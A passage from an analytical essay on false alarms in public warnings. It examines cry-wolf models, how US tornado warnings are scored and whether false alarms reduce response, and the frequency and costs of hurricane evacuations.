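The principle is sound, but the model gives little reason to worry about occasional surprise drills. In the corrected example at a precision of 0.9, orders and unannounced drills together would have to fill more than half of all periods before the worker stopped obeying. If a period is a day, two or four surprise drills a year change almost nothing. They could matter more if people react to false alarms as Roulston and Smith suppose, but the objection would then depend on psychology rather than the worker's calculation.

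### What the game leaves out

The game has one worker, whose chance of harm after leaving is always 1%. In a crowd, people can block the exits or jam the roads, so leaving becomes more dangerous as more people do it. People also copy each other, and Rigos and colleagues say future work should let one person's decision to leave affect the next person's. They exclude people whose presence reduces the danger, such as the operators of a nuclear plant, whose leaving causes a loss that neither w nor v represents.

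The players do not learn. They know the right prior and precision from the start and respond at once, while a real household has to infer both from a handful of past warnings. Other models focus on this learning. In *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022) simulate a flood warning system in which public trust depends on the forecaster's recent successes and failures. In the simulations, a run of false alarms weakens preparedness and leads to more damage, which supports setting thresholds that balance false alarms against misses.

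An agency that warns repeatedly also has a reputation to protect. *Warning Against Recurring Risks*, motivated by the World Health Organization's pandemic alerts, defines that reputation as the public's belief in the accuracy of the agency's information. The agency has to weigh its reputation against getting the right response today, which might give it some of the restraint that the authority in the evacuation game lacks. The evacuation model of Wiens and colleagues also makes trust a factor in the decision, along with the precision of the warning and the cost of leaving.

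In the game, the worker also cannot escape without an order, so no one else can correct a miss by the authority. Rigos and colleagues make this assumption deliberately, to describe people who cannot see or smell the danger, but they know its limits. During the attacks on the World Trade Center in 2001, employees received instructions to stay in the stricken building, and survivors' accounts show that some saved their lives by ignoring such instructions.

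Finally, the game does not model timing. The authority either gives an order or doesn't, so an order that comes an hour late can only be represented as no order. A more realistic version might let h, the chance of suffering the loss despite leaving, rise with delay. If h rose from 1% to 50%, the probability of a threat needed to justify leaving would roughly double, and the most reluctant people would stay behind as the danger approached.

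Rigos and colleagues' main example is the Costa Concordia, a cruise ship that ran aground off the Italian coast in 2012. Its captain faced trial over allegations that he had not ordered the evacuation in time. Rigos and colleagues describe the choice as one between ruining the passengers' holiday for nothing and evacuating too late. They cite the ship as typical of cases in which people value what they are doing more than the authority does.

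The example fits their game poorly. In the cry-wolf equilibrium, such people receive too many orders and ignore most of them, but the passengers were waiting for an order that came late. The closest match is an equilibrium that Rigos and colleagues dismiss as implausible, in which the authority loses so much by giving an order that it stays silent even after a threat signal.

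## Tornado warnings in the United States and whether false alarms reduce response

In Roulston and Smith's model, people obey warnings less as more of them turn out to be false. American tornado warnings are a good test of this because most are false and the National Weather Service has records of its hits, misses and false alarms going back to 1986. Researchers have compared those records with tornado deaths and with what people say they did when warned, but they disagree about whether false alarms reduce response.

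### How forecasters issue and score a warning

The National Weather Service's Storm Prediction Center issues a tornado watch when tornadoes are possible across a group of counties. One of the service's 122 local offices issues a tornado warning, which covers a smaller area and tells people there to shelter at once, when a tornado has formed or seems about to. Forecasters use radar images, atmospheric conditions and reports from people on the ground. They also use gut instinct, according to *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015). The service issued 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025, according to a presentation by its director, Graham (2026).

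In *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, written for the Commerce Department's inspector general, Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) explain how the service scores tornado warnings. The hit rate is the share of a tornado's life, measured in one-minute segments, that fell inside a current warning, averaged over all the year's tornadoes. A tornado with a warning for only the second half of its life counts as half a hit. A warning is a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period. The goals are a hit rate of at least 72%, a false alarm ratio of at most 71% and an average lead time of at least 13 minutes.

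The service met its false alarm goal in 9 of the 12 years to 2022, but it has met neither of its other two goals since 2011. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim and colleagues, 2019) gives an average false alarm ratio of 75%, a common figure in the research. The official ratio in recent years has probably been closer to 70%. At that ratio, about 2,100 of the warnings in 2025 would have been false.

Lead time is the most confusing of the three scores. Bewley and colleagues found that the service defines it on its public pages as the time between the warning and the tornado, but publishes averages over the tornado's whole life. In their example, a tornado in northern Texas in December 2022 stayed on the ground for 16 minutes. The warning came 7 minutes after touchdown, so people at the start of the path had no notice. The official lead time was still 2.65 minutes, because people further along had up to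 9 minutes. Since 2017 this method has added 0.85 minutes, or 12%, to the average. That implies an official lead time of about eight minutes, compared with about seven if the service counted only the notice before touchdown.

Both averages count a missed tornado as zero minutes, so they depend on both how early forecasters warn and what share of tornadoes they miss. Brooks and Correia separate the two. Among tornadoes with a warning before touchdown, the average notice was 18.8 minutes from 1986 to 2011, with no significant trend. Official lead times rose in the first half of that period only because new radars and methods let forecasters warn of tornadoes they would once have missed.

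The national averages are also a poor guide to warnings for the most dangerous tornadoes. The Enhanced Fujita (EF) scale rates tornadoes from 0 to 5 by the damage they do, and only about 44 of the roughly 1,400 in an average year are rated EF3 or higher. The service has met its lead-time goal for these since 2008. This is partly because the lead-time formula adds 30 seconds for each extra minute that a fully warned tornado lasts, and strong tornadoes tend to last longer. But forecasters also warn of a larger share of strong tornadoes before touchdown. For many years after 2000, they did so for about 90% of tornadoes rated 3, compared with 60% to 70% of those rated 0 or 1.

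### Warning fewer people who are not at risk

Until October 2007, the National Weather Service issued tornado warnings for whole counties. A county is much larger than the area a tornado damages, so most of the people who took shelter were a safe distance from the storm. Forecasters now issue storm-based warnings, which cover a smaller area around the storm's likely path.

Sutter and Erickson (2010), in *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*, estimate that Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under county-based tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, or a little under an hour per person each year. They value that time at $2.7 billion a year, about $11.50 an hour. They expected storm-based warnings to cover 70% to 75% less area and so save more than 160 million of those hours a year, worth $1.9 billion.

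Many people carry on as normal during a warning, so the saving in time spent sheltering is smaller. Sutter and Erickson estimate it at 66 million hours a year, worth $750 million, which implies that about 40% of people take shelter. For comparison, *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes* (2010) estimates the total yearly cost of tornadoes, including deaths, injuries, damage and sheltering, at $4.6 billion. The $750 million is an uncertain forecast based on the expected reduction in area. Sutter and Erickson give a 95% chance that the true saving is above $100 million.

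Brooks and Correia found little or no change in the hit rate or lead time when the new warnings came in. Fewer people sheltered needlessly under the new system. Raising the warning threshold would also have reduced needless sheltering, but forecasters would have missed more tornadoes.

The false alarm ratio hardly reflects the benefit of smaller warnings. A county-wide warning counted as correct if a tornado touched down anywhere in the county, even though most of the people warned were never in danger. If a smaller warning covers a quarter as many people and still contains the tornado, each of them is on average four times as likely to be hit, but both warnings count equally in the ratio.

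That difference in risk can determine whether sheltering is worthwhile. Half an hour in the basement costs about $5.75 at Sutter and Erickson's hourly value of time. At the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per life, sheltering is worthwhile when it lowers a person's chance of dying by more than about 1 in 2.5 million. Today's higher wages would raise that threshold to perhaps 1 in a million. For some warnings, sheltering is not worthwhile when the warning covers a whole county but would be if it covered only the storm's path.

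### What it cost to cut false alarms

The next big reduction in false alarms came from a higher warning threshold. On 27 April 2011, tornadoes killed 252 people in Alabama, and a month later another devastated Joplin, Missouri. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that the Weather Service concluded frequent sirens had made many Joplin residents complacent. James Spann, a television forecaster in Birmingham, Alabama, where almost 80% of warnings were false, said he had no doubt that the high false alarm ratio had killed people that year. From 2012, forecasters waited for stronger evidence before issuing warnings.

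| Official score | 2011 | 2015 | Current goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 75% | 58% | at least 72% |
| False alarm ratio | 73% | 70% | at most 71% |
| Average lead time | 15 minutes | 8 minutes | at least 13 minutes |

The hit rate fell by 17 percentage points and the false alarm ratio by only 3, a much worse trade-off than the two to one that Brooks and Correia expect from their model. Part of the difference comes from the shorter warnings that offices began to issue at the same time. The year 2011 also had an advantage in this comparison because it had large outbreaks, and forecasters tend to make fewer errors of both kinds on outbreak days.

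The tradeoff was better for residents than the ratio suggests. Assuming one correct warning for each tornado they caught, forecasters issued about 203 false alarms per 100 tornadoes in 2011 and about 135 in 2015. This rate fell by a third because forecasters issued fewer warnings overall. They avoided about four false alarms for each additional tornado they missed.

Most of those additional missed tornadoes were weak. Eric Waage, an emergency manager in Minnesota, told The Christian Science Monitor that in most parts of the state such tornadoes hit cornfields and forests. But lead time fell by about the same amount for weak and strong tornadoes. For tornadoes with a warning before touchdown, the average dropped from 18.8 minutes to 15.6. Brooks and Correia cite earlier work suggesting that lead time saves lives up to about 15 minutes, with little or no benefit beyond that, so this loss may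 have done little harm to people who still received a warning.

The main argument for the change was that people would take the remaining warnings more seriously.

### Deaths in places with many false alarms

Simmons and Sutter (2009) supply the main evidence for that argument in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*. They used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, to test whether tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 caused more deaths and injuries in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false.

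Simmons and Sutter found that a rise of one standard deviation in the local false alarm ratio, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The estimates vary with the size of the area and the length of time used to measure the ratio, but they found an effect in every version. They also calculated that the decline in the national ratio over those years reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

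The same regression provides little support for the 2012 change. Simmons and Sutter found that lead time affected casualties about as much as false alarms did. They concluded that the service could not reduce casualties by accepting more misses to get fewer false alarms, or the reverse.

Their data cover casualties but don't record whether anyone ignored a warning, and false alarms and deaths could be linked in other ways. An office that deals with many storms that are hard to read on radar may raise more false alarms and also issue vaguer warnings, which would lead to more deaths even if everyone obeyed them. Bewley and colleagues found that offices differed widely on all three scores, even where tornadoes were about equally common, and they could not identify the reason.

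Tornado deaths are also concentrated in very few events. In its reply to Bewley and colleagues, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Weather Service's parent agency, notes that fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes kill anyone and that half of those kill one person. A few disasters can therefore strongly affect the estimates.

The higher estimates are hard to explain only by people ignoring warnings. Suppose that 40% of people shelter, as Sutter and Erickson's figures imply, and that sheltering halves the risk of death. If everybody then stopped sheltering, deaths would rise by 25%, which is less than the 29% at the top of Simmons and Sutter's range. If sheltering gave complete protection, a 12% to 29% rise in deaths would mean that the share of people sheltering had fallen from 40% to between 33% and 23%. More than 40% may well shelter when a violent tornado is close, so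 the share could fall further. Even so, a typical difference in the false alarm ratio would have to change people's behavior a great deal to explain the higher estimates.

### What people say they did

Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned households in counties affected by 17 weather events, mostly tornadoes but also a few false alarms. They called within about a month of each event, completed 804 interviews, and compared the answers with each county's false alarm ratio, averaged over three years.

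Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to take protective action. In their regressions, a ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with 18% lower odds of taking any protective action and 39% lower odds of sheltering, compared with doing nothing. They believed this was the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between false alarms and protective behavior.

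Yet the people they interviewed did not seem to know how common false alarms were. Nearly 65% rated the frequency in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), although in most of these areas more than half of the warnings were false. The ratings were not significantly related to the county's actual false alarm ratio after the regression controlled for other factors, and they did not predict what people did.

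People also defined "false alarm" differently. About 41% described a reasonable warning that did not come true. Another 35% described a warning issued without good cause, and some people in this second group accused forecasters of lying.

It is hard to see how a ratio that people do not notice could affect their behavior. It might work through others, such as a broadcaster who sounds less urgent or a neighbour who stays on the porch. But the result could also come from the way the survey worked:

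- The 804 answers come from only 17 events, so there are at most 17 county ratios to compare.
- The storms ranged from false alarms to EF4 tornadoes, and the regressions do not allow for how dangerous each one looked.
- The three-year average included the year of the event. A false alarm that day would have raised the county's ratio, and it would also have given residents less reason to shelter.
- The response rate was 11%, and 31% of those interviewed were over 65, compared with an average of 13% in the counties concerned.

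Trainor and colleagues themselves urge significant caution, and accept that parts of the causal explanation are missing.

Lim and colleagues found no such link in a larger sample. They ran four surveys with 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. Neither a county's actual false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. As in the earlier survey, respondents thought warnings were more accurate than they are, and their guesses were unrelated to the county figures.

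People who believed false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to shelter. This may be because people who follow the weather closely both notice more false alarms and take warnings more seriously. The actual false alarm ratio showed no effect, but this is not conclusive because the ratio may not vary enough within one region to reveal a modest effect, and people's accounts of their own behavior are unreliable.

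### Evidence from floods, icy roads and air raids

*Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, based on a survey of 997 residents of Kyushu in southern Japan, again reports no significant relationship between each municipality's actual false alarm ratio and the ratio that residents perceived. But in Kyushu, people who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate. The causation could run the other way, since people who stayed home during a warning have a motive to call warnings unreliable.

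After a false alarm, these residents tended to feel less angry and sad and more at ease. The link between perceived false alarms and staying at home was weaker among people who reacted this way. Most residents counted a warning as correct if the river reached a hazardous level, even if it never overflowed. An agency that counts a warning as correct only when there is a flood would record some of those warnings as false alarms.

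In a laboratory experiment, researchers can control how many false alarms people experience, which they could not do in these surveys. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked participants to decide, for each of a series of nights, whether to salt a town's roads, with a large penalty if untreated roads froze. A decision aid recommended when to salt, and the share of its recommendations that were false alarms differed between groups.

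In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, slightly lowering the share of false alarms did not significantly change how often participants followed the advice. Very high and very low shares both led to worse decisions. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved compliance and decision quality, which supports Roulston and Smith's case for publishing probabilities. Because LeClerc and Joslyn set the share of false alarms themselves, differences between storms or towns cannot explain their results. However, participants received quick feedback on many similar decisions and were never in danger, while a household might face one or two tornado warnings a year.

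Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023) measured real behavior more directly in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, using mobile phone location data to track how people moved after air-raid alerts. The response weakened as the war went on. They estimate that Ukraine would have avoided a further 8% to 15% of the civilian casualties in the later stages of the study period if the response had not weakened.

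This is good evidence that people respond less to repeated alerts, but it does not show that false alarms are the cause. Van Dijcke and colleagues suggest that people who live with danger for a long time come to see it as normal, which could happen even if every alert were correct. Some may also have moved less because they were already spending their days somewhere safer. It is also unclear what would count as a false alarm here, since an alert may end quietly because air defences shot the missile down.

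### How well the two models fit

The cry-wolf effect is probably real in some settings, but it looks much weaker than in Roulston and Smith's simplest example, in which nobody would obey tornado warnings. The survey by Trainor and colleagues found the clearest effect of the actual false alarm ratio. In that survey, a rise of ten percentage points in the ratio would reduce the share of people who take any action from, say, 50% to 45%, or half a point for each point of increase, compared with two points in the example.

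The model could fit these findings if λ is small. But tornadoes are very rare for any one household, so even then the model gives little reason to depart from the ordinary cost–loss threshold.

In the evacuation game, people know how good the detector is, but the surveys in the United States and Japan suggest that real people do not. The Weather Service may be like the authority that improves its detector without telling anyone, since Trainor and colleagues note that it does not actively tell the public its yearly false alarm ratios or announce when a warning was false.

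Both models also omit the effect of missed tornadoes on trust. Trainor and colleagues cite work by Ripberger and colleagues (2015) that links both false alarms and missed tornadoes to trust in the Weather Service, and trust to how people say they would respond to a future warning. If that is right, an agency that raises its warning threshold to protect its credibility loses some of the gain by missing more tornadoes.

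The time saved is a better argument for the higher threshold of 2012. Sutter and Erickson's figures imply that people spend about 70 million person-hours a year under storm-based warnings. If 40% of people shelter, the time they lose is worth roughly $100,000 for each of some 3,000 warnings. Avoiding four false alarms therefore saves about $400,000, or 3% of the value of a life. On this rough estimate, accepting one more missed tornado for every four false alarms avoided was worthwhile if it caused fewer than about 3 additional deaths per 100 extra missed tornadoes.

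The true number was probably lower, because most of those tornadoes were weak and very few tornadoes of any kind are deadly. The calculation also omits injuries and the shorter notice before strong tornadoes, either of which could reverse the result. But if Simmons and Sutter are right that the effects on casualties roughly cancel out, the hours saved are a reason to reduce false alarms.

### Better detection by 2026

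More accurate detection would avoid this trade-off, but the last clear improvement Brooks and Correia found was in the early 2000s.

Forecasters now have machine learning programs that use radar data to estimate how likely a storm is to produce a tornado. Holiday, Brooks and colleagues tested one of these programs, TORP, against the Weather Service's warnings from 2018. They suggest a probability of 30% to 40% as a guide for issuing a warning. At a threshold of 30%, up to 70% of the least certain warnings would still be false, so such a program alone would not bring the false alarm ratio close to zero.

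Holiday and colleagues also found lower false alarm ratios in densely populated areas. They take this as a sign that population influences forecasters' decisions. Another possible reason is that more people are there to see and report a brief tornado, so more warnings count as correct.

The Warn-on-Forecast System aims to give earlier notice of tornadoes. It feeds recent radar data into weather models to predict how storms will develop over the next few hours, rather than waiting for signs of a tornado on radar. According to the National Severe Storms Laboratory's *2025 In a Flash*, it has provided up to two hours of lead time. In March 2025, forecasters using it alerted emergency responders in Carter County, Missouri, more than two hours before an EF3 tornado. The laboratory began handing the system over to the Weather Service that year, at first for demonstration use.

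Two hours of warning is more than most households need to reach a basement. In a survey that Brooks and Correia cite, people preferred a little more than half an hour on average. But officials advise people in mobile homes to shelter elsewhere, and getting there takes time. Officials can also use an uncertain early forecast to open shelters and call in staff before anyone sounds a siren. One successful case is not enough to estimate how often these early alerts are false.

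Forecasters could also avoid many false alarms during tornado outbreaks if they could tell sooner that a storm had finished producing tornadoes. Bohlmann matched warnings to individual storms during outbreaks and found that the first warning on each storm was rarely false. Most false alarms came after a storm had already produced a tornado, either between tornadoes or after the last one.

Nobody knows how much recent tools have improved warnings across the country. NOAA's research office listed ten tornado-related projects that had entered operational use since 2020, but Bewley and colleagues found that the Weather Service had not measured how any of them affected its performance. In 2017 Congress set a goal of predicting tornadoes more than an hour ahead. By August 2024, NOAA had not completed six of the ten short-term tasks in its plan for reaching that goal.

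The radar network that TORP and Warn-on-Forecast depend on for data is also ageing. NOAA's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) puts the network at high risk of missing its availability targets by 2030, which would significantly impair the service's ability to issue warnings. NOAA requested an extra $500,000 for a replacement program called Radar Next, but it also proposed ending a program for phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically and can scan a storm much faster than a rotating dish.

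## Hurricane evacuation orders: how many are unnecessary and what they cost

People who follow a hurricane evacuation order leave home for days, whereas a tornado warning means half an hour in a basement. Officials often have to issue the evacuation order two or three days before landfall, when the storm could still hit any of several cities. A city that always evacuates early enough to be safe will therefore evacuate for many storms that go elsewhere. Researchers have estimated how many evacuations are unnecessary, but they are much less sure what each one costs.

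### Why officials have to decide early

The main constraint is clearance time, which The Conversation's *The science, skill and luck behind evacuation order calls* defines as the time between the first car entering the road network and the last one reaching safety. It includes packing and traffic jams. US Army Corps of Engineers studies put it at 20 to 30 hours for the Miami area, assuming that most people obey. The last cars must also be off the road before strong winds arrive, hours ahead of the storm's centre. *What Is Six Hours Worth?* (Regnier, 2020) gives 48 to 72 hours as the typical lead time for an evacuation decision.

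Forecasts at that range leave a long stretch of coast where the storm might land. The National Hurricane Center draws a storm's predicted path as a cone made of circles, each large enough to contain the storm's centre about two-thirds of the time. Kim and Bickel's *Roads or Radar* converts these circles into strike probabilities by assuming that landfalls follow a bell curve around the predicted point, with a standard deviation equal to the circle's radius. The table applies this method to the 2007 circles and two cities on a straight coast. A strike means the centre crosses the coast within 50 nautical miles of the city.

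| Hours before landfall | Radius of circle (nautical miles) | Chance of a strike on a city at the predicted landfall point | Chance of a strike on a city 150 nautical miles along the coast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 179 | 22% | 16% |
| 48 | 124 | 31% | 16% |
| 24 | 69 | 53% | 7% |
| 12 | 39 | 80% | under 1% |

Three days before the storm arrives, the two cities face similar risks. An official who would evacuate one has nearly as good a reason to evacuate the other, even though the storm can strike only one of them. A day before, the difference in risk is obvious, but it is too late to evacuate a city the size of Miami. The method somewhat overstates the spread, and forecasts have improved since 2007, but officials must still decide before they know which city the storm will strike.

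Forecasters also struggle to predict how strong a storm will be. MacKenzie and Regnier (2015), in *A Hurricane Decision Simulator for the U.S. Marine Corps Reserve Forces*, report an average error of almost 14 knots in forecasts made 48 hours ahead, which is more than the difference between a weak category 2 hurricane and a category 3. An official may therefore correctly identify the city at risk but not know how far inland the evacuation needs to reach.

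A small change in the forecast can spare many people from evacuating. Before Hurricane Florence in 2018, South Carolina ordered 1 million people to leave. According to The Conversation, the number fell to 870,000 after three southern counties dropped out of the forecast cone.

### How many false alarms a cautious official must accept

*Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* (Regnier, 2008) estimated the number of false alarms with a model of how Atlantic storms move. Regnier had developed this kind of model with the meteorologist Patrick Harr. *The Effect of Tropical Cyclone Characteristics on U.S. Landfall Probability* (Lederer, 2008) explains how their version works.

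Regnier and Harr divided the Atlantic into cells one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude. Using the 538 tropical cyclones from 1950 to 2002, they counted how often a storm in each cell moved to each other cell in the next six hours. In a region that includes much of the Caribbean, where a turn can determine where a storm comes ashore, they also recorded whether the storm was heading north, west or in another direction. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which a storm's next step depends only on its present state.

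A storm strikes a city in this model if its centre passes through the city's cell or any of six neighbouring cells. If q(j,k) is the chance that a storm in state j will be in state k six hours later, the chance that it will eventually strike the city is

p(j) = sum over all k of q(j,k) × p(k),

with p equal to 1 for any state inside the strike zone. In words, the chance of a strike from here is the average of the chances from everywhere the storm might go next, weighted by how likely it is to go there.

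Officials can order an evacuation whenever the probability of a hurricane strike exceeds a chosen threshold. Regnier (2008) found that if they accept at most a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a strike, at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms. In some locations, over 90% will be.

Suppose ten hurricanes strike a city, and officials evacuate in time for nine. If 76% of all their evacuation orders are unnecessary, they will also order about 28 needless evacuations. If 90% are unnecessary, they will order 81.

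These figures are averages over all the orders. To catch nine storms out of ten, officials must order some evacuations on weaker evidence than they would need to catch only a few, so the least certain orders have much less than a 24% chance of being right. The 10% limit is an assumption about what officials will tolerate, and the cost–loss rule could give a higher or lower limit.

Regnier and Harr acknowledge that the model has little forecasting skill because it uses only past tracks. The National Hurricane Center also has satellites, aircraft and weather models, so the 76% figure is probably too high for a city with today's forecasts. Regnier's 2008 study still shows how quickly false alarms increase when officials try to miss very few storms.

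### What a shorter lead time is worth

If a city could evacuate faster, officials could wait for a more accurate forecast. Regnier (2008) estimates that cutting the lead time for major population centres from 72 to 48 hours would save an average of hundreds of millions of dollars a year in evacuation costs, though the savings would vary widely between places.

The 2020 study uses the National Hurricane Center's forecasts from 2014 to 2018. Regnier found that for some regions with lead times of 48 to 72 hours, each six-hour reduction in lead time can lower the false alarm rate by more than 10%.

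The benefit of a 10% cut in the false-alarm rate depends on how the rate is defined. If a city has ordered nine correct evacuations and 36 false ones, 80% of its evacuations were false. If the rate is the share of evacuations that are false, a 10% cut lowers it to 72%, and the number of needless evacuations falls from 36 to 23. If the rate is the share of harmless storms that lead to an evacuation, the number falls only to about 32. Either reduction justifies the six hours.

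The gain also varies by city. Regnier and Harr, in *Information Forecasting for Hurricane Preparation*, kept the hit rate at 90% and counted false alarms as a share of all storms with more than a 1% chance of striking. With 24 hours' lead time, the share was 36% for Norfolk, Virginia, and 48% for Miami. New Orleans would gain most from shortening its lead time from 24 hours to 18.

They found little benefit from shortening lead times that were already longer than about 40 hours. This seems to conflict with the 2020 result, probably because their earlier study relied on the model of past tracks. Two or three days out, past tracks are little help in predicting where a storm will go, whereas a modern forecast still improves with each update.

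Officials can sometimes benefit from waiting even if they can't speed up the evacuation. Regnier and Harr imagine a hurricane 36 hours away with a 30% chance of bringing hurricane-force winds. In Miami, the forecast is unlikely to improve much for at least 12 hours, so an official might as well order the evacuation now. In Norfolk, forecasters should know within 6 to 12 hours whether the storm will curve out to sea, so it may be better to wait and, if necessary, order a faster evacuation.

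*A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall* (Regnier and Harr, 2006) adds the option of waiting for a better forecast to the cost–loss model. Every six hours, the decision-maker either prepares or waits, knowing that the forecast will improve but that late preparation costs more. Compared with acting as soon as the current probability justifies it, this approach saves up to 8% in examples for Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas. Lederer reports that in 10,000 simulated storms it reduced false alarms by about 25% but slightly increased late preparations and strikes on unprepared targets. That tradeoff may be worthwhile on average, but it would be hard to explain to a city that was hit before it finished preparing.

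Kim and Bickel (2007) note that investment in faster evacuation lets officials wait longer and act on more information, so a transport department can reduce false alarms without better forecasts. In *Investigating Traffic Resilience and Clearance Time in Hurricane Evacuations*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) identify the capacity of the main routes out as a key factor in shortening evacuations.

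### From a million dollars a mile to a family's hotel bill

For years, officials put the cost of an evacuation at a million dollars per mile of coast. In *One Million Dollars per Mile?*, Whitehead (2003) described this as the only estimate then available and tried to replace it with one based on a survey of North Carolina residents who had lived through Hurricane Bonnie in 1998.

The survey covered what people had done and spent during Bonnie (revealed preference) and what they would do in hypothetical storms (stated preference). Whitehead used the answers to predict how many households would leave under different conditions, then multiplied that number by the cost per household. The total for North Carolina's ocean counties ranged from about $1 million to $50 million ($1.8 million to $91 million in 2023 dollars), depending on the storm's strength and the orders officials gave.

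This is far below the traditional figure of $1 million a mile, and the difference matters for Regnier's estimate of the savings from shorter lead times. According to Kim and Bickel, that estimate assumes that 460 miles of coast are evacuated around each target, which would cost $460 million at the traditional figure. If the true cost per mile is a fifth of that figure, avoiding a needless evacuation saves only a fifth as much.

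Household surveys leave out some large costs, however. In *Eastern North Carolina Marine Corps Forces and Installations High Intensity Hurricane Evacuation*, Taylor (2007) estimates that fully evacuating the Marine bases in the same part of the state would cost $30 million to $50 million, as much as Whitehead's highest figures for all households in the ocean counties.

Evacuating also costs households more than it used to. The economist Pallab Mozumder told WBHM that a typical evacuation cost $350 to $550 twenty years ago and $1,500 to $3,000 in more recent storms such as Hurricane Harvey (*1 reason people don't evacuate for hurricanes?*). *As hurricanes become more intense, evacuations are more important and more expensive* (Bisaha, 2024) reports $500 to $2,000 for one family's trip with a hotel and meals.

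### An estimate from phone records

*The Cost of Hurricane Evacuations* (Gellman, Hennighausen and colleagues, 2024) uses location data instead of surveys, drawn from an average of 32.5 million phones a month between 2018 and 2023. The data provider assigned each phone a home neighbourhood based on where it spent most evenings and nights in the previous month. For each neighbourhood in the eight coastal states from Texas to North Carolina, the data show what share of its phones turned up in each county within 500 miles by road.

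They next worked out the cost of each trip, including petrol, maintenance and wear on the car, and the driver's time, which they valued at a third of the average hourly income in the home area. People visit distant counties less often than near ones, and how quickly visits fall as the cost rises shows how much a dollar matters to them. Economists use this travel-cost method to value parks and beaches that charge no entrance fee.

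A hurricane makes people more willing to go elsewhere. Gellman and colleagues measured the two effects together with a regression on nearly 44 million combinations of neighbourhood, county and month. Leaving out the terms for conditions at the destination and for fixed differences between places and months, it is

ln(share visiting the county / share staying home) = −0.0062 × travel cost in dollars + 0.0424 × hurricane at home.

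The last term equals 1 if the home neighbourhood had sustained winds above 39 miles per hour and its county received a federal disaster declaration, and 0 otherwise. A hurricane at home raises the odds of visiting any particular county, compared with staying home, by about 4%. Cutting the price of the trip by 0.0424/0.0062, or $6.84, would have the same effect. Gellman and colleagues interpret this amount as the average person's willingness to pay to escape the hurricane, and use it as the welfare cost of evacuating.

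Willingness to pay was $11.05 per person in neighbourhoods under a mandatory order, $5.23 in those under a voluntary order and $5.59 in those with no order. Only the mandatory-order figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. Voluntary orders seem to have made no difference to whether people left. Richer and better-educated neighbourhoods responded most to mandatory orders.

Finally, they multiplied these amounts by the number of adults each storm affected, and compared each total with the storm's deaths, valued at $11.2 million each. The table shows six of the twelve hurricanes.

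| Hurricane | Estimated cost of evacuation | Deaths | Value of lives lost | Cost as a share of that value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ian (2022) | $120.3 million | 152 | $1,702 million | 7% |
| Nicole (2022) | $97.3 million | 5 | $56 million | 174% |
| Idalia (2023) | $73.7 million | 5 | $56 million | 132% |
| Dorian (2019) | $64.8 million | 10 | $112 million | 58% |
| Ida (2021) | $22.9 million | 96 | $1,075 million | 2% |
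| Sally (2020) | $11.4 million | 5 | $56 million | 20% |
| All twelve | $507.3 million | 430 | $4,816 million | 11% |

### Whether too many people left for Nicole

Hurricane Nicole, a category 1 storm, hit Florida in November 2022, and five people died. The evacuation cost $41 million more than the value of the lives lost, at $11.2 million per life. Gellman and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the evacuation was excessive, because the five deaths happened despite it. Its benefit is the deaths it prevented, which nobody can count directly. The evacuation was worth its cost if at least nine more people would have died without it.

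The ratio in the last column can make a better evacuation look worse. If an evacuation saved everyone, there would be no deaths to compare its cost with, and the ratio would be infinite. Ian's ratio is only 7% partly because 152 people died. *Awareness and Action* (Stopa and Schumacher, 2025) notes that the orders for Ian began only two days before landfall and eventually spread to 29 counties. An earlier evacuation might have cost more and saved more lives, and both would have raised the ratio.

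A fair judgement of the order would also start from the forecast at the time. Nicole may then have had a reasonable chance of arriving as a stronger storm.

Much of Nicole's $97.3 million cost also came from places with no evacuation order. About 10,800 neighbourhoods were in counties with a disaster declaration, but only about 1,350 received a mandatory order and another 1,000 a voluntary one. If each neighbourhood had a similar number of adults, places with no order accounted for roughly $68 million of the total, and their estimated cost of $5.59 per person could easily be zero. Places under mandatory orders accounted for about $22 million, only about half of which was extra cost compared with having no order. On these figures, the mandatory orders were worthwhile if they saved one or two lives.

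Some people leave without an evacuation order, so their travel expenses don't result from one. Bisaha interviewed a man who drove out of New Orleans before Hurricane Francine in 2024 because he had a newborn and feared a power cut, though the city had not ordered an evacuation.

### How much weight the $7 and $11 can bear

The phone records show only whether a phone appeared in a county at some point in a month. A family that fled for three nights to a county it had already visited that month would not change the data, which makes the estimated cost of evacuating too low. The records also mix people who left before the storm with those who left afterwards because they had no electricity or no roof, which makes the estimate too high. Monthly data cannot show which error is larger.

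The estimates also omit lodging and food, so Gellman and colleagues call them conservative. In a survey they cite, about 16% of those who evacuated for Bonnie stayed in a hotel or motel and 70% stayed with friends or family. A rough check suggests the omission could be very large. If a family of four spends $1,500 evacuating, or $375 each, an average of $11 across all residents would mean that only 3% of people left, and far more than that usually leave under a mandatory order.

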